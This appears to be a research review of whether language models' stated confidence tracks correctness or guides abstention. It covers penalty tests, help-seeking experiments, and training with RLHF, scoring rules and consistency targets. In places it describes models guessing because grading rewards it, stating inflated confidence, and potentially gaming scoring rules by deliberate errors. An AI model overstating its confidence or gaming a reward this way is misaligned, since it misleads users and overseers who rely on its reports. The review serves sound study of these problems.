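In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran then asked whether a model's stated confidence predicts its behaviour better than it predicts whether its answers are right. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstention. In a later prompt, it saw its answer again and had to choose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". The *decision–truth gap* is the AUROC of the ratings for predicting that decision minus their AUROC for predicting whether the answer was right.

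The gap averaged 0.16 over 46 conditions, which covered eight models, four question sets, two rating scales and two versions of the abstention prompt. Token-probability confidence was available in 23 conditions, and its average gap was indistinguishable from zero.

The AUROC for the model's decisions could exceed the AUROC for correctness even if the ratings reflected only the chance of being right. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally often, stands by answers it rates above 75%, and withdraws the rest. Every answer it keeps is rated higher than every answer it withdraws, so the AUROC for the decision is 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.67, because many answers rated 60% are right and some rated 90% are wrong.

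Kumaran recognised this problem and tried to solve it by removing from the ratings whatever they shared with token-probability confidence. For each model and set of questions, Kumaran fitted a straight line to predict the rating from the token probability, then subtracted the predicted rating from the actual one to get a remainder. Kumaran argued that if ratings consist of evidence about correctness plus random error, the remainder should predict nothing. If ratings also contain a readiness to commit to the answer, the remainder should predict the decision but not correctness.

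In the models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for predicting the decision and 0.49, about chance, for predicting correctness. In some conditions, answers with a lower remainder were slightly more often correct. Kumaran concluded that stated confidence mainly expresses how ready a model is to stand by its answer.

The test uses token probability as a proxy for the evidence behind the answer. Token probability predicted correctness imperfectly, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, but better than the ratings did. If it had missed much of the evidence reflected in the ratings, the part of the ratings it didn't account for should also have predicted correctness. That part did not, so an incomplete proxy is unlikely to explain the result.

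The assumption that random error would predict nothing is harder to defend. Suppose a model overestimates its chance of being right whenever an answer contains a familiar name. It will rate those answers too highly and stand by them too often, though they are no more accurate than the rest. The remainder would then predict the decision but not correctness, as Kumaran found, even though the rating was only a mistaken estimate of correctness. If such errors vary as much as the evidence does, and the model withdraws half its answers, a remainder consisting only of error would have an AUROC of 0.83 for the decision and 0.5 for correctness.

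These results therefore cannot show whether the stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate that also guides the decision. Either way, a user who took the number as the chance of being right would be misled. But in the second case the stated confidence is faithful, because the model acts on the same estimate it states. The method may also explain some of the gap, since the model rates its confidence and makes its decision after reading the finished answer, while its token probability comes from writing the answer.

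The gap was just as large in models that reason in writing before they answer. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B on four sets of questions, with accuracy ranging from 7% to 94%. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness, and the median gap was 0.16. In the seven combinations where Kumaran could remove correctness and token-probability confidence from the ratings, they kept a median of 87% of their power to predict the decision.

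For these models, however, token probability is a poor proxy because it is often close to 1 once a model has finished reasoning. Kumaran therefore measured it either near the end of the reasoning or just afterward. In four of the seven combinations, this measure was worse than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, so removing its effect could still leave plenty of evidence in the ratings.

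Kumaran also tested whether the activations of Gemma 4 31B predict its later decision about whether to abstain. Immediately after the answer, before any mention of abstention, a probe could predict that decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. We should expect some difference, because the model computes its decision from much the same text, while the correctness of its answer depends on facts it may not have.

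Steering gave better evidence of a causal connection. Kumaran took the direction that separated high stated confidence from low, removed the part it shared with the direction for token probability, and added the remainder while Gemma was deciding whether to withdraw an answer. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma withdraw more answers, while steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because Gemma withdrew only 15% of answers without steering. The remaining direction can therefore influence the decision, but it could represent either an estimate of correctness or a readiness to commit to an answer.

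### Raising the penalty for errors

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a test called RiskEval that, unlike the experiments above, told models the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining earned nothing. Answering therefore gains points on average when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is the rule for loss-averse bettors with λ in place of k.

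At a penalty of 10, the threshold for answering is 10/11, or about 0.91. A model that is 90% sure would lose 0.1 points on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain 0.45. The threshold is 0.09 at a penalty of 0.1 and 0.99 at a penalty of 100.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models on very difficult expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. As the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100, the models hardly changed how often they declined to answer. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. Their stated confidence didn't change much either, which is reassuring because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

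The researchers then calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. For penalties of 10 or more, this greatly improved most scores on the two harder sets. They took this as evidence that the models' stated confidence was useful but the models were not acting on it. The table shows three of the ten models. Scores are divided by 1 + λ, and declining every question would score 0.

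| Questions | Model | Average stated confidence | Score from own decisions | Score with the threshold applied |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| | GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| | Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.94 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.95 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| | GPT-5-nano | 0.68 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| | Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.92 | −0.262 | −0.030 |

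On Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models still scored below 0 with the threshold applied, so declining every question would have scored higher. The threshold is optimal only if confidence is calibrated, and these models were far too confident. GPT-5-nano appears to gain most because its confidence was lowest. On GPQA Diamond, its own decisions matched the threshold's only 0.5% of the time. It was answering nearly every question, so the threshold must have ruled out nearly every answer, and its score of 0 is what a model gets for declining every question.

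There is some evidence elsewhere that stated confidence is useful. Three models scored slightly above 0 on GPQA Diamond. On the school mathematics problems, applying the threshold gave eight models scores that were above 0 and higher than those from their own decisions, but by at most 0.019. With 128 problems at each penalty, one wrong answer changes the score by more than 0.007, so a few answers could account for these improvements. Most of the gain in RiskEval therefore comes from answering fewer questions, and only a little from choosing the right ones.

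The prompt may also have discouraged abstention. It contained the scoring rules followed by an instruction to give a best answer and state confidence in it, which a model could reasonably treat as a request to answer.

### The wording of the choice and the size of the cost

How a prompt offers abstention can affect how often a model abstains much more than the scoring rule does. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer earned nothing, and abstaining earned a stated fraction of a point, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above that fraction. At a fraction of 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the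 fraction from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it.

To check whether the models were weighing their uncertainty carefully, Moon compared their decisions on the same question when abstaining earned different amounts. If a model declines to answer when abstaining earns half a point, it should also decline when abstaining earns more, unless its estimate of its own accuracy has changed. Without the added line, individual models broke this pattern on up to 40% of questions, so the 91% alone doesn't show that they were weighing their uncertainty carefully.

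The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy could not fully explain the failure. In a separate test, Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct and asked them to use a stated threshold to decide whether to give it or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.037.

These small models did not follow their stated confidence closely either. They answered only about 6 percentage points more often when it was above the threshold than when it was below, and that difference depended on how Moon marked the answers. The link between confidence and abstention in GPT-4o and the other larger models may not hold for models this small.

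Penalties can also have little effect on whether a model asks for help. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let seven open models either answer a question or consult an expert of known accuracy. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point, but models lost up to 1.5 points for waiting for the expert. At the maximum penalty, a model that consulted the expert scored −0.5 or less even when the expert was right, while answering alone could not score below 0. The models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases.

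The models' requests for help depended on their confidence, which the researchers had measured separately. With no penalty for waiting, the models asked for help on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth and 0% to 52% in their most confident tenth. But a penalty of 0.1 points increased requests by 12 to 14 percentage points in four of the models. The researchers also ran a shorter version with 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and in 16 of them the request rate at the highest penalty was reliably above half.

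A further experiment repeated the check that RiskEval needed, with a program that used each model's stated confidence, after calibration, to choose between the model's answer and an expert's. The program scored 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the model's own choices did. A program that used only the model's average accuracy scored just as well, so the whole gain came from applying the scoring rule consistently, and the model's confidence in each answer added nothing.

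### Models that do respond to stated risk

Servajean and Servajean found a clear response to risk in larger models. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium the same three sentence-classification tasks as before, but some prompts said that wrongly giving one of the two answers carried a high risk. The researchers then calculated the criterion for choosing between the answers:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

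A criterion c of 0 means no preference for either answer. For the woman listening for the doorbell with a d′ of 2, moving c from 0 to 0.6 would mean noticing 66% of real rings instead of 84%, and imagining a ring on 5% of silent occasions instead of 16%. On all three tasks, GPT-5's criterion was more than 0.6 from 0 in the direction of the safer answer, whichever answer was risky. It was also clearly different from its value when the prompt mentioned no risk. The other two models usually shifted toward the safer answer too, though a few of the changes were too small to be sure of.

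Sensitivity mostly stayed the same, with only four of the 27 comparisons of d′ between prompts showing a clear difference. If the models had avoided risky answers by replacing some of their answers at random, d′ would have fallen. For example, if the listener changed a fifth of her "ring" answers to "no ring" regardless of what she had heard, her d′ would fall from 2 to about 1.6. The models therefore seem to have changed their answers mainly where the evidence was weak, which requires some information about their uncertainty.

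This conflicts with RiskEval less directly than it might seem. The prompts in this experiment described the risk in words and let the models choose the other answer, so they did not have to convert a penalty into a threshold or leave a question unanswered. The experiment compared a high risk with no stated risk, so it shows that the models adjusted in the right direction, but not whether they would adjust more for a larger risk.

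### Bets and coherent decisions

Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to have models bet on their answers. They asked three models for fair betting odds on their answers to questions about causes, about 70% of which the models answered correctly. GPT-4o gave even odds in 55% of cases. GPT-4-turbo gave even odds or lower every time, although it had stated a confidence of at least 95 out of 100 for 78% of its answers. The models may have interpreted "odds" differently, with high odds meaning either a likely outcome or a large payout, so these replies are weak evidence of their confidence.

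Pawitan and Holmes also measured how often the models kept their answers when asked to reconsider. Mistral Large 2 kept only 13% of its answers after a plain request to think again carefully, but 98% when the request followed a question about its confidence and explained that such checks were routine. So how often a model keeps its answers can change greatly without any new evidence.

A bet with stated gains and losses avoids the ambiguity of odds. A prompt in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers a bet on which of two experimental conditions will have the higher average result. A loss subtracts 1 point, and a win adds 19, 9, 4 or 2 points, depending on the bet. These bets are worth accepting when the probability of winning is above 5%, 10%, 20% and 33% respectively. If a model accepted the bets with gains of 19 and 9 points but refused the other two, its choices would imply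 a probability between 10% and 20%, which a researcher could compare with the probability the model states.

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities stated by six small Gemma and Qwen models with the decisions those models made. In one case, a student had passed none of nine university courses. The researchers first asked for the probability that the student would drop out. In a new conversation, they asked whether to offer support, given a cost of 100 for supporting a student who didn't need it and 1,000 for failing to help one who then dropped out. With these costs, offering support is better whenever the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. Other versions presented equivalent choices as bets, insurance or trades.

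When the models gave only a probability and a decision, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. Adding stakes also changed the probabilities, by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation explains. Models may therefore report different confidence when something is at stake, although RiskEval found little sign of this in larger models.

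Letting the models reason in writing reduced the contradictions considerably, to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, without any training. Yamin and colleagues then trained all six models on examples that paired their own earlier probabilities with the decisions those probabilities implied. After this training, the same three models, still reasoning in writing, contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases presented in familiar ways.

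The training carried over well to new subjects but less well to new kinds of payoff. When the researchers left a whole class of presentation, such as bets and trades, out of the training, models trained to answer without reasoning still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases in that class. Part of what they had learned depended on how the training examples described the payoffs. The probabilities also concerned outside events, so these results show how well a model can act on a number it states, but not whether confidence in its own answers guides its behaviour.

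### Following confidence while ignoring the stakes

Signal detection theory helps to reconcile most of these findings, because a decision to abstain has its own sensitivity (how closely abstention follows confidence) and criterion (the confidence level below which the model abstains). The model in the earlier example states 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally often and stands by an answer only above 75%, so its confidence perfectly predicts its behaviour. But its behaviour takes no account of the stakes if it keeps the same criterion however serious an error would be.

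| Penalty for an error | Best policy | Average score with the best policy | Average score with the fixed criterion |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Answer everything | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 10 | Decline everything | 0 | −0.33 |

The abstention experiments by Kumaran and colleagues mainly tested whether confidence predicts which answers a model withholds, and found that it does. RiskEval mainly tested whether models change how confident they must be before answering when the penalty for a wrong answer changes, and they hardly did. The models that consulted an expert showed both patterns, since they asked more often when they were less confident but did not ask less often when the penalty for asking rose.

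However, a model's criterion for abstaining changes with the prompt. It shifted in GPT-4o with an instruction to abstain below a given confidence, and in GPT-5 with a verbal warning. Mentioning the option to abstain had a very large effect on the small models in Moon's study. Penalties stated as numbers have had the least effect. A model's abstention rate under one prompt is therefore a poor measure of its uncertainty.

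The failure to respond to penalties is also only weak evidence that stated confidence is unfaithful, because a model could report its uncertainty accurately and still use the wrong threshold for withholding answers. Stronger evidence would be a model whose stated confidence, under a single prompt, had no relation to which answers it withheld. Moon's small models came close to this, but the larger models in Kumaran's experiments did not.

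### Whether points in a prompt are stakes

Betting measures human confidence because people want the money. When a researcher tells a language model that it will lose ten points for a wrong answer, the loss usually has no consequence outside the prompt. The points may still affect the reply as a description of what the user wants. In that case the experiment tests how well the model follows an instruction, which may be quite different from how it behaves when an error would interfere with something it is trying to do.

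Some of the failures are calculation errors. In the experiments by You and colleagues, all seven models could nearly always pick the larger of two numbers. When they had to work out which action would score more from the accuracies and charges, they chose correctly only 59% to 69% of the time. When they were given both expected scores, they were right 83% to 99.7% of the time. But even when the researchers put the expected score for consulting the expert into the question-answering prompt, the first small charge still made every model ask for help more often, so calculation errors don't explain all of the failures.

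Rewards during training are closer to real stakes because they change how the model behaves afterwards. Moon describes a 2025 study in which Mohamadi and colleagues trained some models with a fixed penalty for errors and another with a varying penalty stated in the prompt. At high penalties, the fixed-penalty models did better than an externally applied threshold. The model trained on varying penalties responded only weakly to the penalty in its prompt. Training with a penalty can evidently shape a model's criterion without teaching it to adjust to a new penalty stated in the prompt.

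A better experiment would first check whether the model is trying to win the prize. Researchers could use the no-loss choice described earlier, in which the model either wins a prize if its answer is right or enters a lottery for the same prize. Some of the lotteries should have a 0% or 100% chance of winning. If a model enters a 0% lottery or turns down a 100% one, it either has not understood the choice or is not trying to win, and researchers could not infer its confidence from its other choices. If the model passes this check, they could compare its stated confidence with the lottery chance at which it switches from its answer to the lottery, without having to convert a penalty into a threshold.

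The researchers could then give errors real consequences within a task. Suppose a model has to complete a research assignment with a limited number of searches. Each wrong answer to an intermediate question uses up ten searches, while leaving the question for a person to answer uses none. In a control condition, the model would lose ten points for the same mistake but no searches. The researchers should vary the number of searches at risk, and in some runs the actual loss should differ from the one in the instructions, so that the model can discover the actual loss as it works.

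If the model became more cautious as the real loss grew but ignored the points, RiskEval's results would mostly reflect stakes that were irrelevant to the model's task. If it responded to the stated penalty but not to the actual loss, it would be following the instructions without learning from the consequences. If it passed the lottery check but neither the stated penalty nor the actual loss changed its criterion, it could probably tell which of its answers were doubtful but could not adjust its caution to the size of the loss from an error.

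## What training changes in the report

Developers can change the confidence a model states without teaching it new facts. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and write replies that people like. Depending on what this later training rewards, the confidence score a model writes after an answer can come to track its accuracy, the consistency of its answers, or neither.

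### Training on human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each reply. The developer then adjusts the language model so its replies score higher. If the reward model scores confident replies more highly, the language model will learn to state more confidence, whether or not its answers improve.

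Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found this bias in the reward models they tested. They took pairs of replies, one that people had preferred and one they had rejected, and added random confidence ratings. When two replies differed only in their rating, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the one with the higher rating, even if it was a reply that people had rejected. When the researchers put ratings of 0 to 3 on the preferred replies and 7 to 10 on the rejected ones, the reward models scored the rejected replies higher much more often than before.

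They also compared two pairs of models before and after preference training. The models' ratings on everyday multiple-choice questions were spread across the scale before training, but mostly near the top afterwards. In models the researchers trained themselves, standard preference training generally raised accuracy but worsened calibration and lowered AUROC.

The data used to train reward models rarely include confidence ratings, so these results don't show that people prefer high numbers. The reward models may have learned to favour confident prose and applied that preference to numbers. Leng and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the reward model to favour high ratings only on replies that people had preferred. With Llama 3 8B, this lowered calibration error on school mathematics problems by 6.44 percentage points compared with standard training, and slightly raised accuracy.

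In an early comparison from 2023, OpenAI graphed GPT-4's token-probability confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after this kind of training. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining favours calibration. If a model gave too much probability to a whole group of texts, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its training error, so training tends to correct the excess. Reinforcement learning optimizes a different quantity and need not preserve calibration.

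*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's results as evidence that instruction training and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. It also describes a newer finding that instruction-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

Later comparisons suggest that the effect depends on the training method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three ways of training Qwen3 4B on the same data. Supervised training, in which the model imitates example answers, restored good calibration after earlier reinforcement learning had damaged it. More reinforcement learning left the AUROC about the same, at 0.809, while training on preferences between pairs of answers lowered it to 0.785. These two methods also reduced calibration error, but mainly because the model got more questions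 right.

The effect also depends on when researchers measure confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it reasoned in writing, but its confidence after reasoning was the most useful for identifying reliable answers. A single comparison before and after training, like the one for GPT-4, would not show this difference.

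### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues point out that under this kind of grading, declining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained false statements.

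Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. One leaves the remaining 30 unanswered and scores 70. The other guesses on those 30, gets 6 right and scores 76. Developers who train or select models for high scores will therefore favour the one that guesses.

Such habits can persist even when a user asks the model to behave differently. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

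They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points. The model that declined 30 questions would still score 70, while the one that guessed would score 76 − 24 × 3, or 4.

RiskEval used the same rule, and models hardly responded to the penalties in their prompts, so adding a threshold to a test would probably change little by itself. The proposal depends on developers training their models to do well on tests with thresholds, which is why Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the tests that developers already compete on.

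Right-or-wrong grading explains why models guess, but not why they then state high confidence. The grade ignores the stated number, so training on it doesn't reward a model for making that number informative. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5 7B by rewarding it only for right answers to questions about a set of paragraphs. It then answered 63% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, as we would expect if it stated 100% confidence every time. The model was already badly overconfident before this training, with a calibration error of 0.53, and the error fell because more of its answers were right.

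### Rewarding confidence that matches correctness

A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best average score when she states the true chance of an event. The simplest example is a squared-error penalty. If a model states confidence q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when its answer is right and q² when it is wrong. If its chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

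The model's choice of number affects only the (q − p)² term, which is smallest when q equals p. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being correct, stating 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24, while stating 0.9 gives 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33.

With this penalty alone, a model could give an answer certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and avoid any penalty. Damani and colleagues therefore added one point for a right answer. A model that accurately states its chance p of being right then scores p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. This is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0 for one certain to be wrong, so the model scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that likelihood accurately.

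Under some proper scoring rules, a model can still score higher by answering wrong on purpose than by answering honestly. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer honestly stated with 60% confidence would earn about −0.07 on average, while a deliberate error stated with 0% confidence would earn 0.

The researchers trained the model on 20,000 questions, each with a set of paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence as a number. The table compares the results on this task with averages over six other sets of questions.

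| Training | AUROC, same task | Calibration error, same task | AUROC, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretraining only | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers, with confidence from a separate trained model | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and squared-error penalty | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

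Adding the penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. Its benefits carried over to new tasks, although the calibration error there was still large, at 0.21. They carried over less well when the researchers trained the model on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.60 on other subjects. The penalty improved calibration much more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Removing the analysis raised the calibration error on the training task only to 0.09, while adding it to the model rewarded only for right answers reduced that model's error from 0.37 to 0.34.

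Later work found that the method can improve calibration without improving discrimination. Wang, Luo and colleagues applied it to Qwen3 8B in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. Before training, this model and two others gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using the replies it produces, so it had few chances to reward low confidence. The trained model was 39.1% less accurate on one set of mathematics problems than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

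To fix this, Wang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate examples with a wide range of confidence levels. They had it attempt each problem 50 times, then gave each attempt a confidence halfway between the success rate on that problem and the attempt's own score, which was 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeeded, the right ones got 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average confidence still matched the success rate of 0.6. Starting reinforcement learning from this model improved both calibration and discrimination for all five methods they tried.

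A scoring rule compares the stated number only with the answer key, so a model can earn the reward by using any cue that predicts its errors. In the paragraph task, one such cue is a missing paragraph, which anyone reading the question could notice. The model could learn to write a low number when the text lacks the answer, without using any internal uncertainty about the answer it gave. Its stated confidence would then predict its errors well but would not report an internal state.

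### Training a model to report its consistency

A second approach teaches the model to report how consistently it answers, regardless of whether those answers are correct. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions, mostly about obscure subjects, and measured how often the other answers contradicted each one. It then rewrote each answer to include a phrase that matched its consistency, such as "possible" for 40% to 55%, "likely" for 55% to 70% and "certain" for over 90%. Finally, it trained the model to produce the rewritten answers.

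This training raised OLMo 2 13B's cMFG faithfulness score from 0.52 to 0.78 on new questions of the same kind. Asking the original model to express its uncertainty raised the score to only 0.58. The trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of questions, so the improvement carried over, at least to other short factual questions. The model's accuracy fell by up to 3.3 percentage points.

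The model's phrases carried information about its consistency. It used the whole range of phrases, with "impossible" in about a third of its answers and "certain" in about 2%, and scored 0.78. If it had used the phrases in those proportions without regard to consistency, it would have scored only about 0.63. Still, 0.78 is less impressive than it looks, since a model that always sounded half sure would score 0.75.

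Some of the phrases could still mislead readers. The trained model answered, for example, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us". The model gave that name more than once in a few attempts, and "unlikely" referred to how seldom it would repeat the name, but a reader could reasonably take the sentence as a claim about who directed the film.

The larger problem is that a model can be consistently wrong. If a model always wrongly gives 1985 as the year Portugal joined the European Economic Community, this training would teach it to call that answer certain. The researchers acknowledge that faithfully reporting confidence in a wrong answer can mislead users. Training with a scoring rule would push the model's confidence in that answer towards zero, if the model could learn to recognise questions of that kind. Its stated confidence would then better predict whether the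 answer is correct, but would no longer reflect how consistently the model gives it.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) combines the two approaches. Google's Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and set a confidence target for each question based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The original, preregistered plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn false answers.

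The plan failed because nearly all of the 1,107 remaining questions had targets of about 95%, which left the model almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. Its AUROC fell to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The study should have stopped there under its preregistered rules.

Cacioli then restored the other 893 questions as an exploratory test. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774, though accuracy was still only 49.7%. A control model trained with the same targets in random order had an AUROC of 0.501, so practice at writing confidence ratings could not explain the gain. The first model had learned to write almost only 5% and 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and 77% of those it rated 95%.

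On multiple-choice questions from other subjects, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the training also changed the format of the answers, which makes the accuracy gain hard to interpret.

Cacioli describes the targets as derived from the model's self-consistency, but they depend on how many answers are right, so setting them requires an answer key. For the model that always says "1985", the target would be 5%, whereas a target based purely on agreement would be close to 100%. The answer key also explains why the ten-sample score predicted correctness almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. A model that gets a question right ten times out of ten will nearly always get it right again. Nobody could calculate that score without knowing the answer, so it is a poor benchmark for what the stated confidence should achieve.

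### Training a model to judge what it knows

Park and colleagues trained models to say whether they know an answer. They asked the model a trivia question in one conversation and "Do you know the answer?" in another, so that it could not base its judgement on an answer it had just written. The model earned 2 points for saying "yes" and answering correctly, 0 for saying "yes" and answering wrongly, and 1 for saying "no", whether or not its answer was right.

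If the chance of a right answer is p, saying "yes" earns 2p points on average and saying "no" earns 1. The reward teaches the model to say "yes" when its chance is above 50%, so it sets a criterion as well as encouraging discrimination between right and wrong answers. Counting correct answers also prevents the model from scoring well without trying to answer. When the researchers rewarded only agreement between the judgement and the result, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to everything and to deny knowing anything.

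Training used an *evolution strategy* because the reward depends on two separate conversations. This method makes many copies of the model with small random changes, scores each copy on both tasks, and moves the original model towards the changes that scored best.

In Qwen2.5 3B, the AUROC of the probability of "yes" rose from 0.60 to 0.75. Training the same model with an existing calibration method cut its calibration error from 73.3% to 2.1% but raised the AUROC only to 0.64.

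The training transferred to three other sets of factual questions and to Chinese, Korean and Spanish. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, type-2 d′ rose from 0.30 to 1.12 on one of the English sets and from 0.39 to 0.66 on another. Since type-2 d′ can change when a model becomes more willing to say "yes", the smaller gain is weaker evidence than the larger one. The judgements also carried over to a prompt that allowed "I don't know" as an answer, where the 3-billion-parameter model's decision to answer or decline matched its accuracy 78% of the time, up from 60%.

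These models might have learned to recognise familiar subjects instead of checking whether they could recall an answer. To test this, Park and colleagues taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then trained its self-judgement only on real trivia. Its type-2 d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Familiarity from pretraining can't explain this, because the events were invented. But the model answered only about half of the fictional questions correctly, probably in large part the half it had studied. If so, it could have predicted its success just by recognising the questions it had studied, without checking whether it could recall the answers.

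### A self-report or a guess about difficulty

All three kinds of training can produce a number that predicts errors on new questions. This alone does not show that a model is reporting an internal state, because the number might only reflect how hard the questions are.

One test for privileged access is to train another model to make the same predictions. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether Llama would answer exam-style questions correctly. Given only the question, Llama predicted correctly 77.6% of the time and Qwen 78.2%. When they were also given the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the correct answers itself.

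An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the past results of eight models predicted their successes better than separate predictors each trained on a single model's results, with an AUROC 0.041 higher on average. This suggests that much of what confidence training teaches is a general skill of judging questions and answers, which any capable model can learn.

But a comparison across all questions can hide a small amount of private information, because models tend to get the same questions right. In experiments by Ashuach and colleagues, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. On the factual questions where the two models differed, a model's own activations had a slight advantage. This advantage grew in the later layers, which would be consistent with those layers retrieving facts specific to that model. Researchers should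 compare trained self-reports on questions where the models differ.

Changing what the model knows would be a stronger test. Researchers could invent two groups of people and train the model on texts about both, but include birthplaces for only one group. If names and questions appeared equally often for each group, their familiarity wouldn't indicate whether the model had learned the answer. Confidence based on the subject or wording of the question would rise equally for both groups, so if stated confidence rose only for the birthplaces the model had learned, it would have to depend on something about the model's own memory.

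That result would still not show which part of its memory the model was reporting. Researchers could test this by altering the activations involved in recalling a birthplace while leaving the question unchanged. When the alteration disrupts recall, the model's stated confidence should fall if it is based on recall, but stay the same if it is based on the question's difficulty. Researchers should run the test before and after confidence training, because training might connect the stated number to an existing internal signal or teach the model a new way to estimate difficulty.

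### What developers ask models to do

In its constitution for Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning. OpenAI gave more specific advice in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. It ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five broad values, including honesty and transparency, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style.

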